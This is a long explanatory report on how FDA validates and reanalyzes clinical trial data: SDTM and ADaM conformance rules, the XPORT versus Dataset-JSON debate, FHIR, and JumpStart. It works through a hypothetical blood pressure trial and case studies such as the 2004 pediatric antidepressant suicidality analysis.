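These rates date from a period when a failed check had no consequences, so they are a poor guide to what sponsors did later. Since September 2021, FDA has sent back submissions that fail, so any that reached a reviewer should have passed. FDA reports nearly 100 percent compliance in fiscal year 2025 among the types of application that must use the eCTD, but that figure measures whether sponsors used the right folder structure, not whether the datasets in the folders followed SDTM or ADaM.

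## What automated checks catch, and the limits of the file format

The technical rejection checks show only that a submission contains its most basic files. Other programs read the datasets row by row and can find a misspelled code, a malformed date or two patients with the same identifier. Data can follow the standard without being useful or true, so a clean report is easy to overrate.

Data conform if they follow SDTM or ADaM. They are fit for review if a reviewer can use them to answer questions about the drug, and true if they match what happened to the patients. BP301 could fail on any one of these alone:

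| Property | How BP301 could fail | Who or what could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The sponsor adds a column for cuff size to VS | A program that compares VS with the standard |
| Fitness for review | Half of the people who quit have "OTHER" as their reason | A reviewer who wants to know why they quit |
| Truth | The form has 138 where the chart has 148 | An inspector with the chart |

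FDA warns sponsors not to treat the conformance criteria in CDISC's guide as the "sole determinant of the adequacy of submitted data."

### Conformance, business and validator rules

CDISC's conformance rules turn the text of its standards into statements that a program can test. For example, a program can report an error if it finds VSCUFF, the sponsor's own column for cuff size, in the vital signs dataset (VS). CDISC published a guide to writing these rules in December 2016, according to PHUSE (2018).

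FDA's business rules describe what its reviewers need from the data, and FDA (2014) called them quality checks on how well the data may support useful analysis. In April 2017, FDA had 45 of these rules for clinical data and 41 for animal studies, according to Pinnacle 21's *FDA's New Business Rules Explained* (2017). Duplicate records, an example from Pinnacle 21's *Confusing Data Validation Rules Explained*, show why FDA wants such checks. Suppose patient 1047's week 8 reading appears twice in BP301's vital signs data and both copies reach the analysis dataset. Each row looks normal, but the mean change on the pill goes from −11 to −11.8.

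The validator rules are the tests that FDA's software runs. One rule, SD0083, produces the message "Duplicate USUBJID." As PHUSE reproduces it, the rule requires each subject's identifier to be unique across all trials in the submission. It can catch two patients who share an identifier. But if the sponsor gives one patient a new identifier in BP302, the data pass because both identifiers are unique, even though this mistake makes pooled rates wrong.

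In November 2018, FDA added CDISC's conformance rules to its own list of validator rules, which grew from 163 to 480, according to Pinnacle 21's *FDA Validator Rules 1.3 Released* (2018). In May 2026, FDA was still offering business rules from May 2019 and validator rules from December 2022, both published before it began supporting the version of SDTM it now requires.

FDA expects sponsors to test their data against the conformance and business rules before submitting, and suggests they also review the validator rules to understand what the reviewer will have. Sponsors can send sample datasets for FDA to validate, but reviewers do not look at these. Sponsors should correct any data that break a rule or, if the discrepancy is meaningful, explain it in the reviewer's guide.

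Sometimes it is better to explain a reported error than to change the data. If the nurse took patient 1047's blood pressure twice because the first reading seemed high, a program may report the two rows as duplicates. Deleting one would clear the error but remove a real measurement. Sometimes FDA's advice also conflicts with CDISC's, for example on the treatment arm of people who fail screening, and the sponsor can't satisfy both. A submission with a few well-explained errors may therefore be more reliable than one with no reported errors.

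### A clean report with two possible baselines

StudySAS Blog's *Your SDTM Passed Validation. That Doesn't Mean You're Safe* gives an example of a description that can pass validation and still be unclear to a reviewer. The define file explains the baseline flag for laboratory results as the "last non-missing result prior to treatment." This leaves unclear how to treat a sample from the day of the first dose, and what to do if nobody recorded the time.

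In BP301, the answer could decide whether the pill appears to harm the liver. Suppose patient 1047 takes the first dose on 8 September and has these results for ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is injured:

| Date | Time | ALT (units per liter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 09:10 | 30 |
| 8 September | Not recorded | 62 |
| 3 November | 10:05 | 66 |

If the sponsor assumes that the nurse drew the second sample before the dose, the baseline is 62 and ALT has hardly changed by week 8. If the sponsor excludes that sample, the baseline is 30 and ALT has more than doubled. Either way, the dataset has one flagged baseline with a valid date and unit, so it passes the automated checks.

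The blog's improved rule counts a sample from the first-dose date only if the site recorded both times and took the sample before the dose. That makes the baseline 30. The rule isn't necessarily the best, since the nurse may well have drawn the blood before giving the dose, but a reviewer who reads it knows what the sponsor did and can try the alternative.

The rules are even worse at catching false data. If a site invented a patient and made up a plausible reading for every visit, the rows would pass the checks and might even look cleaner than those of patient 1042, who missed a visit.

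### A file format from 1989

Some of FDA's instructions to sponsors concern only the format of the file that carries the data, the SAS XPORT version 5 transport file (.xpt). For example, FDA tells sponsors not to put an unbalanced apostrophe, as in "Parkinson's," in a column label, and to use only ASCII characters in names and labels. The format dates to 1989, and FDA has used it for submissions since 1999, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

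In an XPORT file, column names can have at most 8 characters and column labels at most 40, which is why CDISC uses names like VSSTRESN. The label for that column, "Numeric Result/Finding in Standard Units," is exactly 40 characters. Accented letters and non-Latin scripts are risky because some software displays them incorrectly or cuts the value short.

Each text column also has a fixed width, and the file pads shorter values with blanks. If a sponsor leaves a column 200 characters wide for 10-character values like "BP301-1042", every row contains 190 blanks, or 190 megabytes in a dataset with a million rows. FDA tells sponsors to set the width to the longest value they have. Even so, padding can waste up to 70 percent of the space, according to *Breaking Free from the XPT*, a 2026 paper by programmers at GSK, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson. The format has no compression, and FDA doesn't want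 sponsors to compress the files.

If a dataset exceeds 5 gigabytes, FDA asks for it both whole and in pieces of no more than 5 gigabytes. The sponsor has to explain in the reviewer's guide how it split the dataset.

XPORT is still in use partly because it is open. SAS published the record layout, so anyone can write a program to read the files, and FDA notes that converting the data doesn't require software from any specific vendor. Drug companies, their contractors and FDA have also been building programs around it for decades. FDA held a public meeting on alternatives in 2012 and later considered an XML format, but kept XPORT.

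### The case for Dataset-JSON

The current candidate is Dataset-JSON, a CDISC format for tables based on JSON, the text format that most web services use to exchange data. A simplified file with patient 1042's blood pressure looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "VS",
  "label": "Vital Signs",
  "records": 3,
  "columns": [
    {"itemOID": "IT.VS.USUBJID",  "name": "USUBJID"},
    {"itemOID": "IT.VS.VSSEQ",    "name": "VSSEQ"},
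    {"itemOID": "IT.VS.VSTESTCD", "name": "VSTESTCD"},
    {"itemOID": "IT.VS.VSSTRESN", "name": "VSSTRESN"}
  ],
  "rows": [
    ["BP301-1042", 1, "SYSBP", 150],
    ["BP301-1042", 2, "SYSBP", 138],
    ["BP301-1042", 3, "SYSBP", null]
  ]
}
```

A person can read a Dataset-JSON file without special software. Each itemOID can point to the column's entry in the define file, and the rows contain no padding. The SDTM data are otherwise the same, so a new format would not resolve patient 1047's baseline, and VSSTRESN would keep its name until CDISC changed it.

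Sam Hume of CDISC argues in *Why JSON for Datasets?* that almost every programming language supports JSON, which makes it easier to build the conversion and viewing tools a new standard needs. He also considers the Dataset-JSON standard ready to use. CDISC developed it, so he is not neutral, but FDA's early work also favored JSON. In 2022, FDA scored JSON, XML and a newer version of XPORT against its requirements, and JSON scored highest. From September 2023 to April 2024, FDA ran a pilot with CDISC and PHUSE to show that the format could carry study data without loss and without significantly disrupting business operations. FDA concluded that Dataset-JSON had potential, and in April 2025 it asked for comments on adopting version 1.1.

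Marc Ellison, in *I read all the FDA feedback on Dataset-JSON*, counted 40 replies, of which 35 were in favor and two against. Ellison works for Instem, a software company that had already built the format into one of its products. But he also reports the objections, many of them from supporters:

- Eleven replies raised the lack of compatible tools or the price of updating them, while five said their tools were ready. Some named Pinnacle 21's software as incompatible with version 1.1. FDA's own checking tool in 2017 was a version of that software.
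- Seven worried about the speed of the change or wanted FDA to accept both formats for a time.
- Four feared difficulties if other countries' regulators stayed with XPORT.
- Four raised the handling of decimal numbers. XPORT stores numbers in a binary form designed for IBM mainframes, while JSON writes them out as text, so a conversion can alter the last digits of a weight such as 74.84274105 kilograms. That matters if a program tests whether two values are exactly equal.
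- Two pointed out that anyone can open and change a JSON file in a text editor, whereas XPORT files are hard to edit.

### FDA's test in 2025

Later that year, FDA tested the format with data from five clinical and three nonclinical studies. Volunteers from industry submitted each study three times: as the original XPORT files, as JSON files converted from them, and as XPORT files converted back from the JSON. FDA wanted to confirm that it could receive all three and that the data stayed intact.

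In its June 2026 assessment, FDA concluded that Dataset-JSON "does not demonstrate superiority over existing processes." It also found that adopting the format too early could make reviewers and analysts less productive. FDA plans to take part in further tests but has set no dates. Its action plan from the same month lists testing as in progress and adoption as pending.

The test was a poor way to find out whether the new format is better, because data that start in XPORT already have short names, short labels and basic characters. Converting them to JSON can't show what a sponsor could do without those limits. Converting the data to JSON and back can show that the conversion is safe, which FDA needs to know before it accepts the files. FDA's account includes no error counts, file sizes or review times, so outsiders can't judge the size of the risk to productivity. The risk is plausible,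 since reviewers would gain little at first and would have to work with less familiar tools.

A common format is useful mainly because everyone else uses it. XPORT slightly inconveniences each sponsor on every study, while replacing it would be a large burden on sponsors and FDA all at once. This favors keeping XPORT even when most people would prefer another format. FDA has changed versions of SDTM several times without the same difficulty, probably because a reviewer can still open a dataset that has a few unfamiliar columns, but can't begin a review if the software can't read the file.

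Accepting both formats for a while would make the change easier but slower. If FDA announced in January 2027 that it would require Dataset-JSON, and gave the 24 months' notice it gives for entirely new standards, the requirement would apply to studies starting on or after 15 March 2029. Data from a five-year trial that started in February 2029 could still reach FDA in XPORT in 2034, so reviewers would need tools for both formats until then.

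### Hospital records and FHIR

Two weeks after asking about Dataset-JSON, FDA asked in *Exploration of Health Level Seven Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources* (2025) whether sponsors should be able to submit some study data in FHIR, a standard that hospitals and software companies use to exchange health records. The question concerns real-world data, which come from routine care, such as hospital records and insurance claims. Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks input on using HL7 FHIR standard for collecting RWD* (2025) that FDA pointed to how common FHIR data have become. Systems usually exchange FHIR records as JSON, which was one of FDA's reasons for considering Dataset-JSON.

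ACRO (2025), the association of contract research organizations, noted in its reply that sponsors currently have to format real-world data like any other clinical study data. Real-world data can fit that format poorly. A hospital measures blood pressure when a patient comes in, so the record has no week 8 visit and no row for a missed one. To fill VS, the sponsor has to decide which reading counts as week 8. Duke-Margolis (2025), a health policy institute at Duke University, supports Dataset-JSON but doubts that it would entirely solve this problem. It warns that the required standards don't suit complex real-world data and that some of the data may be lost.

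Submitting the records in FHIR would avoid some of that conversion, but it would move work to the reviewer. Sponsors sometimes use patients from hospital records as a comparison group for a trial. If the trial data are in SDTM and the comparison group's data are in FHIR, someone at FDA has to convert them to one format before comparing them.

FDA had announced no decision by June 2026. It was also working on ways to use hospital records without giving up SDTM. In the OneSource project, FDA and the University of California San Francisco use electronic health records as a direct source of data for a breast cancer trial, so that staff have less to retype. Direct transfer would prevent a typing error like the one that turned 148 into 138 on patient 1042's form. Another project has produced mappings from FHIR to SDTM, which FDA's experts have reviewed and the National Cancer Institute will publish.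 Sponsors could use these mappings to start from hospital records and still submit the columns reviewers know.

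## What FDA reviewers do with the data

Suppose BP301 is the main trial in an application for a new blood pressure pill, and the submission has passed the checks on arrival. If the active ingredient is new to FDA, the agency counts its decision deadline from a filing date 60 days after the application arrives. Under its user-fee goals, FDA aims to act on 90 percent of these applications within 10 months of that date, or within 6 months for drugs given priority review. FDA also has a pilot program for drugs it considers national priorities, and its slides from a February 2026 town hall list a review period of 30 to 60 days for them. Sponsors in the pilot send parts of the application early, but a reviewer on that timetable still has little time to repair a dataset.

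### JumpStart

CDER's Office of Computational Science automatically connects incoming study data to the center's review software, according to FDA's *Office of Computational Science*. The office also created JumpStart, a service in which its data specialists run initial analyses for the review team. Clinical reviewers received the results within two weeks of submission, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER's Automated NDA Assessment Tool May Expand Beyond Clinical Reviews* (2014).

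FDA's *How JumpStart Works* describes the service's two parts. The data fitness part covers the quality of the data, which analyses they allow and which review tools will work on them. Suppose a tenth of BP301's adverse events have no start date, and the main safety table depends on those dates. If the reviewer learns this in the second week, the sponsor has time to go back to the sites for them. The safety part gives an overview of the drug's harms and suggests where to look more closely.

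The automated fitness check was called DataFit. Pinnacle 21's *FDA JumpStart and DataFit* (2014) lists its aims, which included installing the company's validation software at FDA and writing extra rules to test whether data are "fit for use." The company also expected sponsors to receive fewer requests for data after submission. The slides present the company's aims for its own product rather than measured results.

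FDA's *The Need for JumpStart* explains that applications had grown in number and complexity, and that the agency needed standardized data, and tools built for that data, to keep up. The JumpStart service started small, with 30 full-service sessions for reviewers reported in BioPharm International's *CDER Publishes Drug Safety Priorities*. By 2023, FDA had automated much of the service's delivery and added standard tables, figures and custom analyses, according to its *2023 OTS Annual Report*, which covers the whole Office of Translational Sciences. FDA's *2025 OTS Annual Report* added that reviewers had used AI-assisted tools in more than 100 submissions, with qualified staff checking the output. Neither annual report gives the number of applications that received a fitness analysis, or how often the analysis found a serious problem.

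### Recomputing the main result

The statistical reviewer works mostly on whether the drug is effective. In the small version of BP301, four people took the pill and four took placebo. Their changes in systolic pressure at week 8 are:

| Patient | Treatment | Change | DTYPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | Pill | -12 | LOCF |
| 1047 | Pill | -15 | |
| 1051 | Pill | -9 | |
| 1056 | Pill | -8 | |
| 1044 | Placebo | -4 | |
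| 1046 | Placebo | -6 | |
| 1049 | Placebo | -2 | |
| 1053 | Placebo | -4 | |

The mean change is −11 on the pill and −4 on placebo, so the pill lowered pressure by 7 points more than placebo did. An ordinary t-test gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −11.4 to −2.6, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant by the usual convention. If the study report gives the same figures, the reviewer has reproduced the sponsor's calculation.

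In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer changes an assumption and recomputes the result. Patient 1042's −12 is the obvious value to change because it is the only estimate in the table. If the reviewer replaces it with 0, meaning no change, the mean on the pill becomes −8 and the difference from placebo shrinks to −4, with a confidence interval from −11.8 to 3.8. The interval now includes zero, partly because the effect is smaller and partly because results vary more among the four people on the pill. Whether this trial shows that the pill works therefore depends on one estimated value, which the reviewer can find because the sponsor flagged the row.

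The reviewer can reanalyze the same data under other assumptions. The sponsor assigned patient 1043 to the pill, but the patient never took it and doesn't appear in the table above. Patient 1044, whose pressure was 140 at baseline, had two readings near week 8, and the sponsor used the later one.

| Assumption | Mean on pill | Mean on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's | -11 | -4 | -7 |
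| Leave out patient 1042 | -10.7 | -4 | -6.7 |
| Patient 1042 did not change | -8 | -4 | -4 |
| Include patient 1043, with no change | -8.8 | -4 | -4.8 |
| Include both, with no change | -6.4 | -4 | -2.4 |
| Use patient 1044's earlier reading | -11 | -2 | -9 |

The last row makes the pill look better, so a reviewer who reported only the other rows would give a misleading picture. Some rows also rest on more plausible assumptions than others. For patient 1042, plausibility depends on whether the patient kept taking the pill while away. The decision depends on whether any reasonable assumption makes the benefit disappear.

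In a real trial, one missing patient would hardly affect the average, but many could. Suppose 300 people took the pill and the mean change was again −11. For 60 of them, the sponsor had carried forward earlier readings, which also showed a mean change of −11. If those 60 had actually not changed, the overall mean would be −8.8, and the difference from placebo would fall from −7 to −4.8.

### Tables of harm

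Sponsors plan the main test of effectiveness years ahead, but harms are often unexpected, so medical reviewers run a broad set of standard tables. *Better Data, Better Tools, Better Decisions* (Rosario, 2018) lists the tables that the Office of Computational Science produced when Rosario directed it. They include the reasons people left each arm, serious adverse events by arm, adverse events that more than 2 percent of people had, and changes in laboratory results and vital signs over time. A reviewer can also open a graphical profile of a single patient.

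One of the office's tools, MAED, compares adverse events between arms at every level of the MedDRA dictionary, from individual terms to whole organ systems. Suppose 6 of 300 people on the pill fainted, and 2 of 300 on placebo. The risk is three times as high on the pill, or 1.3 extra cases per 100 people. The reviewer can also group terms, such as "Syncope" (fainting) and "Presyncope" (nearly fainting). If that brings the counts to 15 and 9, the relative risk falls to 1.7. The wider group catches cases that a site described differently, but it can also dilute a real effect with milder complaints.

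MAED marks the adverse event terms on which the trial arms differ significantly. Among 400 terms that the drug doesn't affect, up to about 20 could cross the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. A marked term therefore gives reviewers a reason to read the patients' records, but is a weak basis for a warning on its own.

Reviewers use a rule called Hy's law to look for possible cases of dangerous liver injury caused by drugs. A rise in the enzyme ALT is more worrying if the liver is also failing to clear bilirubin, a waste product. A possible case is usually defined as ALT above three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin above twice its own upper limit. Patient 1047, whose ALT was 66 at week 8, doesn't qualify if the upper limit for ALT is 40.

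The rule works badly for people with existing liver disease. Someone with an ALT of 130 before treatment is already over the ALT threshold, and a later rise could come from the disease or the drug. Rosario describes a tool that her office's research fellows built for trials in these patients. It plots each person's change from baseline, which works only if the datasets include the baseline results and identify them consistently.

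### Which sites to inspect

FDA can't inspect every hospital in a large trial, so it must choose which sites' records to compare with the data. The standard tables include a breakdown of participants by site. According to its 2023 annual report, FDA also has a Site Selection Tool that automates part of the choice, and software that generates the patient listings inspectors take with them.

A reviewer can use the analysis data to find which sites most affect the result. Suppose patients 1047 and 1049 came from the same hospital. Without them, the mean change is −9.7 on the pill and −4.7 on placebo, and the difference shrinks from −7 to −5. An effect that large makes the hospital a good candidate for inspection, even if its data look normal. If inspectors then found its records unreliable, the reviewer would already know the trial's result without them.

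FDA publishes some figures for the studies that its Office of Translational Sciences oversees, mainly animal studies and comparisons of how the body absorbs two versions of a drug. In 2023 the office assessed more than 2,000 sites to decide whether they needed an inspection, and carried out more than 200 inspections and remote assessments. In 2025 it assessed over 500 sites and again carried out more than 200 inspections and remote assessments. These counts exclude most hospitals in trials like BP301.

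### Nine antidepressants without a common definition

FDA's best-documented reanalysis predates the requirement for standardized data. In June 2003, GlaxoSmithKline reported to FDA that children and adolescents who took its antidepressant paroxetine in trials had more possibly suicide-related events than those on placebo. The company had searched its adverse event data electronically, and reviewers who did not know which treatment each patient received then picked out the relevant events. In July, FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search and review their data the same way.

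The companies' answers were hard to compare because each company could count different events. GlaxoSmithKline's main category consisted of events that "the sponsor considered to represent possible suicidality," according to Psychiatric News. The summaries were so incomplete and contradictory that FDA decided to start again with data on each patient, Psychiatric News reported in 2004.

*Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) describes how FDA staff designed a standard file structure and sent it to every sponsor. The file had 19 variables, including age, sex, the severity of depression at the start, earlier suicide attempts and time on treatment. The data came from 23 company trials and one trial funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, known as TADS. *Results of the Analysis of Suicidality in Pediatric Trials of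 Newer Antidepressants* (Hammad, 2004) reports that FDA had considered 25 company trials but left out one that tested the prevention of relapse and one that had no control group.

Putting the trials' data in a common layout did not fill in information that had never been collected. Only six of the variables, such as age and sex, had complete data in all 24 trials. Twenty-one trials had no information on earlier psychiatric hospital stays, and nine had none on substance abuse. The reviewers dropped a variable from a trial if it was missing for more than 10 percent of the trial's patients. Otherwise, they filled the gaps with "no" for yes-or-no questions and the trial's average for numbers. These rules are simple and somewhat arbitrary, but other researchers can see what they were.

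FDA also had to find the events. It told sponsors to search for pieces of text such as "suic," "overdos," "hang" and "gas," and to send a written summary of each match, along with summaries of serious events and accidental injuries. A search like this finds many irrelevant events, since "gas" can match "gastritis." Ten experts assembled by Columbia University then classified the summaries without knowing who had taken the drug. These steps left 120 patients:

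| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Summaries from company trials | 427 |
| Remove events unrelated to suicidality or self-harm | 167 |
| Remove self-injury without suicidal intent | 156 |
| Count each patient once, by the most severe event | 130 |
| Keep events during treatment or up to a day after | 109 |
| Add patients from TADS | 120 |

In 89 of the 120 patients, the event was clearly suicidal thinking or behavior. The rest had injuries of unknown intent or too little information to classify.

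FDA presented its results in September 2004, fourteen months after its request to the other companies. *The Food and Drug Administration’s Deliberations on Antidepressant Use in Pediatric Patients* (Leslie, Newman and colleagues, 2005) reports that FDA's outside advisers met on 2 February 2004 and recommended stronger labels before the results were ready. On 22 March, FDA asked companies for new warnings.

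### What the pooled trials showed

Across the trials in the 2006 paper, 61 of 2,414 patients on the drugs (2.5 percent) and 26 of 2,073 on placebo (1.3 percent) had clear events. Two more patients with clear events were taking an older comparison drug. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

Hammad and colleagues calculated a risk ratio within each trial and then took a weighted average, so that each trial's treated patients were compared only with its own placebo group. The overall ratio was 1.95, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. Only one trial, TADS, had a statistically significant result by itself, with 9 events among 109 patients on fluoxetine and 2 among 112 on placebo, a ratio of 4.62. Most trials were too small to detect such a difference, so without the pooled analysis a reader could have dismissed each one.

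Small numbers also made the ratio hard to calculate. In one trial of venlafaxine, 5 of 102 patients on the drug had an event and none of 94 on placebo did, so the ratio would have zero as its denominator. The usual correction adds half a person to each of the four counts, those with and without an event in each arm. The ratio becomes (5.5 ÷ 103) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 95), or about 10.1, with an interval from 0.57 to 181. Ten trials had no events in one of the arms. Four had no events in either arm, so they could not contribute to the ratio.

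The overall finding held in the sensitivity analyses. The ratio was 1.75 under a statistical model that allows the true effect to vary among trials, and 2.19 when the uncertain injuries were included. But in the seventeen trials that used depression questionnaires with an item on suicidal thoughts, scores on that item worsened no more often on the drugs than on placebo (ratio 0.92, interval 0.76 to 1.11). The reviewers called the conflict "somewhat troubling" and suggested that questionnaires given at scheduled visits could miss events between visits.

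For paroxetine, the reanalysis broadly confirmed what the drug's maker had reported. Clear events occurred in 16 of 641 patients on the drug and 4 of 548 on placebo. The pooled ratio was 2.65, with a confidence interval that began at 1.00, so the result was of borderline statistical significance. The larger change was for the other eight drugs, as FDA's advisers agreed in September 2004 that the risk was best understood as applying to all antidepressants. On their recommendation, FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and a guide for patients. It did not advise against all use in children.

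FDA staff described the strength of the evidence differently over time. Laughren (2004), in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting*, told the advisers that the data were not "black and white," because results varied among drugs and even among trials of the same drug. Two years later, FDA called the analysis the first systematic demonstration of a causal link. The published paper is more cautious, raising the possibility that treated patients became more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts, or that trial staff paid them more attention because of other side effects. Random assignment makes it likely that the drugs caused the extra reports, but doesn't show whether they caused more suicidal thoughts. The ratio for suicidal behavior alone was similar, at 1.90, which makes greater willingness to talk a less convincing explanation.

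The reviewers also warned against ranking the nine drugs, since companies may have differed in how thoroughly they looked for and reported events. Under today's standards, FDA would not have had to design its own file, and much of the basic data would have been in the same columns, but someone would still have had to read the 427 summaries.

### A flu drug with one failed trial

FDA did a more ordinary reanalysis when it reviewed Relenza, an inhaled influenza treatment it approved in 1999. *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice on anti-influenza drugs*, a comparison of American and European reviews, describes how FDA's statisticians independently analysed the key results. The sponsor had three main trials, one each in the Southern Hemisphere, Europe and North America.

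FDA's reviewers concluded from their reanalysis that the drug had a relevant effect in the first two trials, which supported the sponsor's case. They judged the North American trial negative because the estimated effect was small and statistically inconclusive, even though the trial was large enough to detect a useful one. The negative result was a particular problem because FDA was deciding for North American patients. Averaging all three trials could have hidden the difference.

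Michael Elashoff, the statistical reviewer, had another objection, which did not persuade his clinical colleagues. More than 70 percent of the trial participants had influenza, but he expected the figure to be below 20 percent among people who would be prescribed the drug. If the drug shortened influenza by 1.5 days and did nothing for other illnesses, the average benefit would be about 1 day in a trial where 70 percent had influenza, but 0.3 days in a practice where 20 percent did. Recomputing the trial's result would not reveal this problem, because it comes from who entered the trial.

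### Diabetes trials since 2016

FDA requires experts to adjudicate heart attacks and similar events in large heart safety trials of diabetes drugs. In a study published in 2018, FDA staff tested whether ordinary adverse event reports would have given the same result. They searched the reports using standard groups of MedDRA terms, estimated the drugs' effect from the matches, and compared that estimate with the one based on the experts' decisions.

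According to Rosario, the two agreed in adequately designed trials. Narrow groups of terms produced fewer false matches than broad ones but missed more real events. For example, a narrow search for heart attacks might include only clear diagnoses, while a broad one adds raised levels of a heart protein in the blood. The agreement suggests that less adjudication could be enough in some trials, but Rosario's summary gives no trial counts or effect sizes, so a reader can't tell how close it was. The trials were also large and slow, and those with results by 2018 had almost certainly started before the data requirement took effect.

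A later project used data from new drug applications to study how large diabetes trials need to be. According to FDA, its staff concluded in 2024 that trials in adults with type 2 diabetes could enroll fewer people and still produce valid efficacy results. A single sponsor could not easily do the same analysis, since a company normally has patient-level data only from its own trials and whatever data it can get from others.

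Reanalysis can also produce findings that deserve less trust than the original result. FDA staff reexamined public data from ACCORD, a trial that compared intensive and standard control of blood sugar. Women tended to have more hospital stays or deaths from heart failure under intensive control, but men did not. The analysts did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made and described the finding as a hypothesis for other studies to confirm.

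### How often reviewers recompute everything

FDA publishes no count of full reanalyses. Its Office of Translational Sciences reported more than 10,000 reviews in 2025 and contributed to the approval of 46 new drugs, but FDA does not report how many reviews involved rebuilding a dataset, rerunning the main analysis or getting a different answer. The Relenza comparison describes independent analysis of key results as standard practice, which suggests that some recomputation is common, but not that reviewers routinely reconstruct every result from SDTM.

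Published reviews don't reliably show which results FDA reviewers recomputed. Unless the reviewer labels its source, a table that matches the study report may come from the reviewer's own calculation or from the report itself. If a reviewer finds an error early and the sponsor corrects it, the final documents may contain only the corrected figure. In FDA's *JumpStart Testimonials*, one reviewer wrote that the service gave full confidence in the data, "so did not need to perform independent checks." The reviewer may have meant only checks of data quality. But if others don't recompute results because a data fitness report showed no problems, early automated analysis could reduce independent work.

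FDA publishes few details of some of its analyses. It pooled 31 trials with 155,816 patients to study whether angiotensin-receptor blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, cause cancer. *Risk of cancer with angiotensin-receptor blockers increases with increasing cumulative exposure* reports that FDA used totals from each trial and did not publish the cancer rates behind the result. The paper's author asked FDA for the details in December 2013 and, as far as the author knows, FDA never released them. The author had to use a smaller set of 15 trials that the drugs' sponsors had provided to another group.

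Even the antidepressant paper is a condensed version of a 131-page analysis, according to Psychiatric News, and it leaves out the details of several checks. Published examples also probably exaggerate how often FDA reviewers and sponsors disagree, because a reanalysis that leads to a boxed warning is more likely to be published than one that matches the sponsor's result.

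## Which conditions made reanalysis routine

Common formats often get the credit for making reanalysis feasible, but the dates don't fit. FDA's statisticians reanalyzed the Relenza trials in 1999, five years before CDISC released SDTM. Its staff pooled 24 antidepressant trials in 2004, twelve years before the data requirement began. Reviewers relied on several other conditions too, and most of them arrived before the requirement:

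| Condition | When it arrived |
|---|---|
| Legal right to patient-level data | Before 1985, as case report forms; from 1985, mainly as tabulations |
| Trained staff, paid for partly by user fees | Fees began in 1992 |
| Documented derivations | FDA asked for data definition tables in 1999; ADaM 2.1 followed in 2009 |
| Common format | CDER accepted SDTM from 2004; FDA required it for studies starting after 17 December 2016 |
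| Shared review software | In use by 2011; JumpStart followed in 2014 |
| Automated checks on arrival | FDA began rejecting submissions in September 2021 |

Reanalysis is routine if reviewers can do it on an ordinary application before the decision is due, without setting up a special project. FDA does not publish a count of reanalyses, so the best evidence on each condition comes from places and periods where that condition was missing.

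### A right to ask and a duty to send

If FDA had no right to patient-level data, a sponsor could send only averages, and reviewers couldn't recompute them. European regulators can request patient-level data, but companies don't have to send datasets with every application. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, applicants send summaries or PDF listings of each patient's data, which can hinder analysis and slow the evaluation.

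Since September 2022, EMA has run a pilot in which companies volunteer their datasets. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) reports that it had covered ten applications by June 2025. The trial data in the first five followed SDTM and ADaM, so Europe had both the right to these data and a common format. But EMA's 2024 interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, found that regulators knew little about the data standards, varied in their ability to analyze trial data, and needed more statistical programmers and suitable software.

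In the pilot's survey, 83 percent of respondents saw some added value in having the data from the start. They had chosen to take part, and the report does not compare their review times with those for other applications. EMA has since extended the pilot until further notice. Proposed EU legislation would require companies to send the data with new applications, and Psarelli estimated in slides that it would take effect in 2028 or later.

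The European case suggests that a right to request data in a common format is not enough to make reanalysis routine. Europe also lacked the duty, skills and software to some degree, so its case can't show which of these gaps mattered most.

### What the common format added

Without a common format, FDA reviewers had to learn a sponsor's layout before they could analyze its trial. To pool trials, they also needed all the data in one layout, which FDA had to design itself for the antidepressant analysis.

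FDA twice hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to evaluate electronic submissions, as part of its user-fee commitments. The firm's *Assessment of the Impact of the Electronic Submission and Review Environment* (2011) found SDTM data in only 22 of 220 NDAs and supplements from fiscal year 2010, six years after CDER began accepting the format.

The firm's later report, FDA's *Assessment of the Impact of Electronic Submissions and Data Standards*, has data to early 2017. By fiscal year 2016, 54 percent of CDER's submissions included at least one study in SDTM. (FDA staff, who counted differently, gave 76 percent for NDAs.) The firm also compared the 44 SDTM domains with the analyses in FDA's template for clinical reviews and found that the domains covered the standard safety analyses well. Analyses of effectiveness depend more on the disease, and reviewers often used ADaM datasets for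 them instead. Some reviewers also complained that SDTM results were in mixed units, and sometimes used ADaM datasets for that reason.

The common format helped most with the broad search for harms, because reviewers run similar tables on every drug and may need to compare several trials. For the main result of a single trial, the analysis dataset and its documentation matter more than the common format.

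### Documentation that reviewers could use

Without documented derivations, a reviewer could still try a different rule for BP301's missing readings but could not check whether the sponsor had followed its own rule.

Sponsors can meet the formal requirements and still explain little. In focus groups for the later FDA assessment, reviewers said the reviewer's guides they received were not useful. They wanted a plain-language explanation of the steps in each analysis, not just the SAS code. The assessment has no figures on how much time reviewers lose to poor documentation. FDA was not tracking which submissions included ADaM datasets, so the firm could not compare reviews with and without them.

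### Checks and software

For decades, FDA had no automated checks on applications when they arrived, so reviewers found problems themselves and wrote to the sponsor. In a sample that Booz Allen Hamilton examined closely, FDA sent information requests on 56 applications. It sent the first request within 60 days for 44 of them, and 21 of those first requests concerned problems with the fitness of the data, such as missing values.

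The checks that FDA began enforcing in 2021 would probably prevent only some of those requests. The later FDA assessment identified four SDTM datasets that reviewers need for most clinical analyses: demographics, reasons for leaving the trial, and two on the doses people received. The rejection checks cover only the demographics dataset. The firm recommended adding the datasets that matter most to reviewers to the checks.

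JumpStart's analysts look more deeply at the data. Applications that went through the service led to more requests about data fitness on average, probably because the analysts found problems that others would have missed or found later. FDA may also have chosen more difficult applications for the service.

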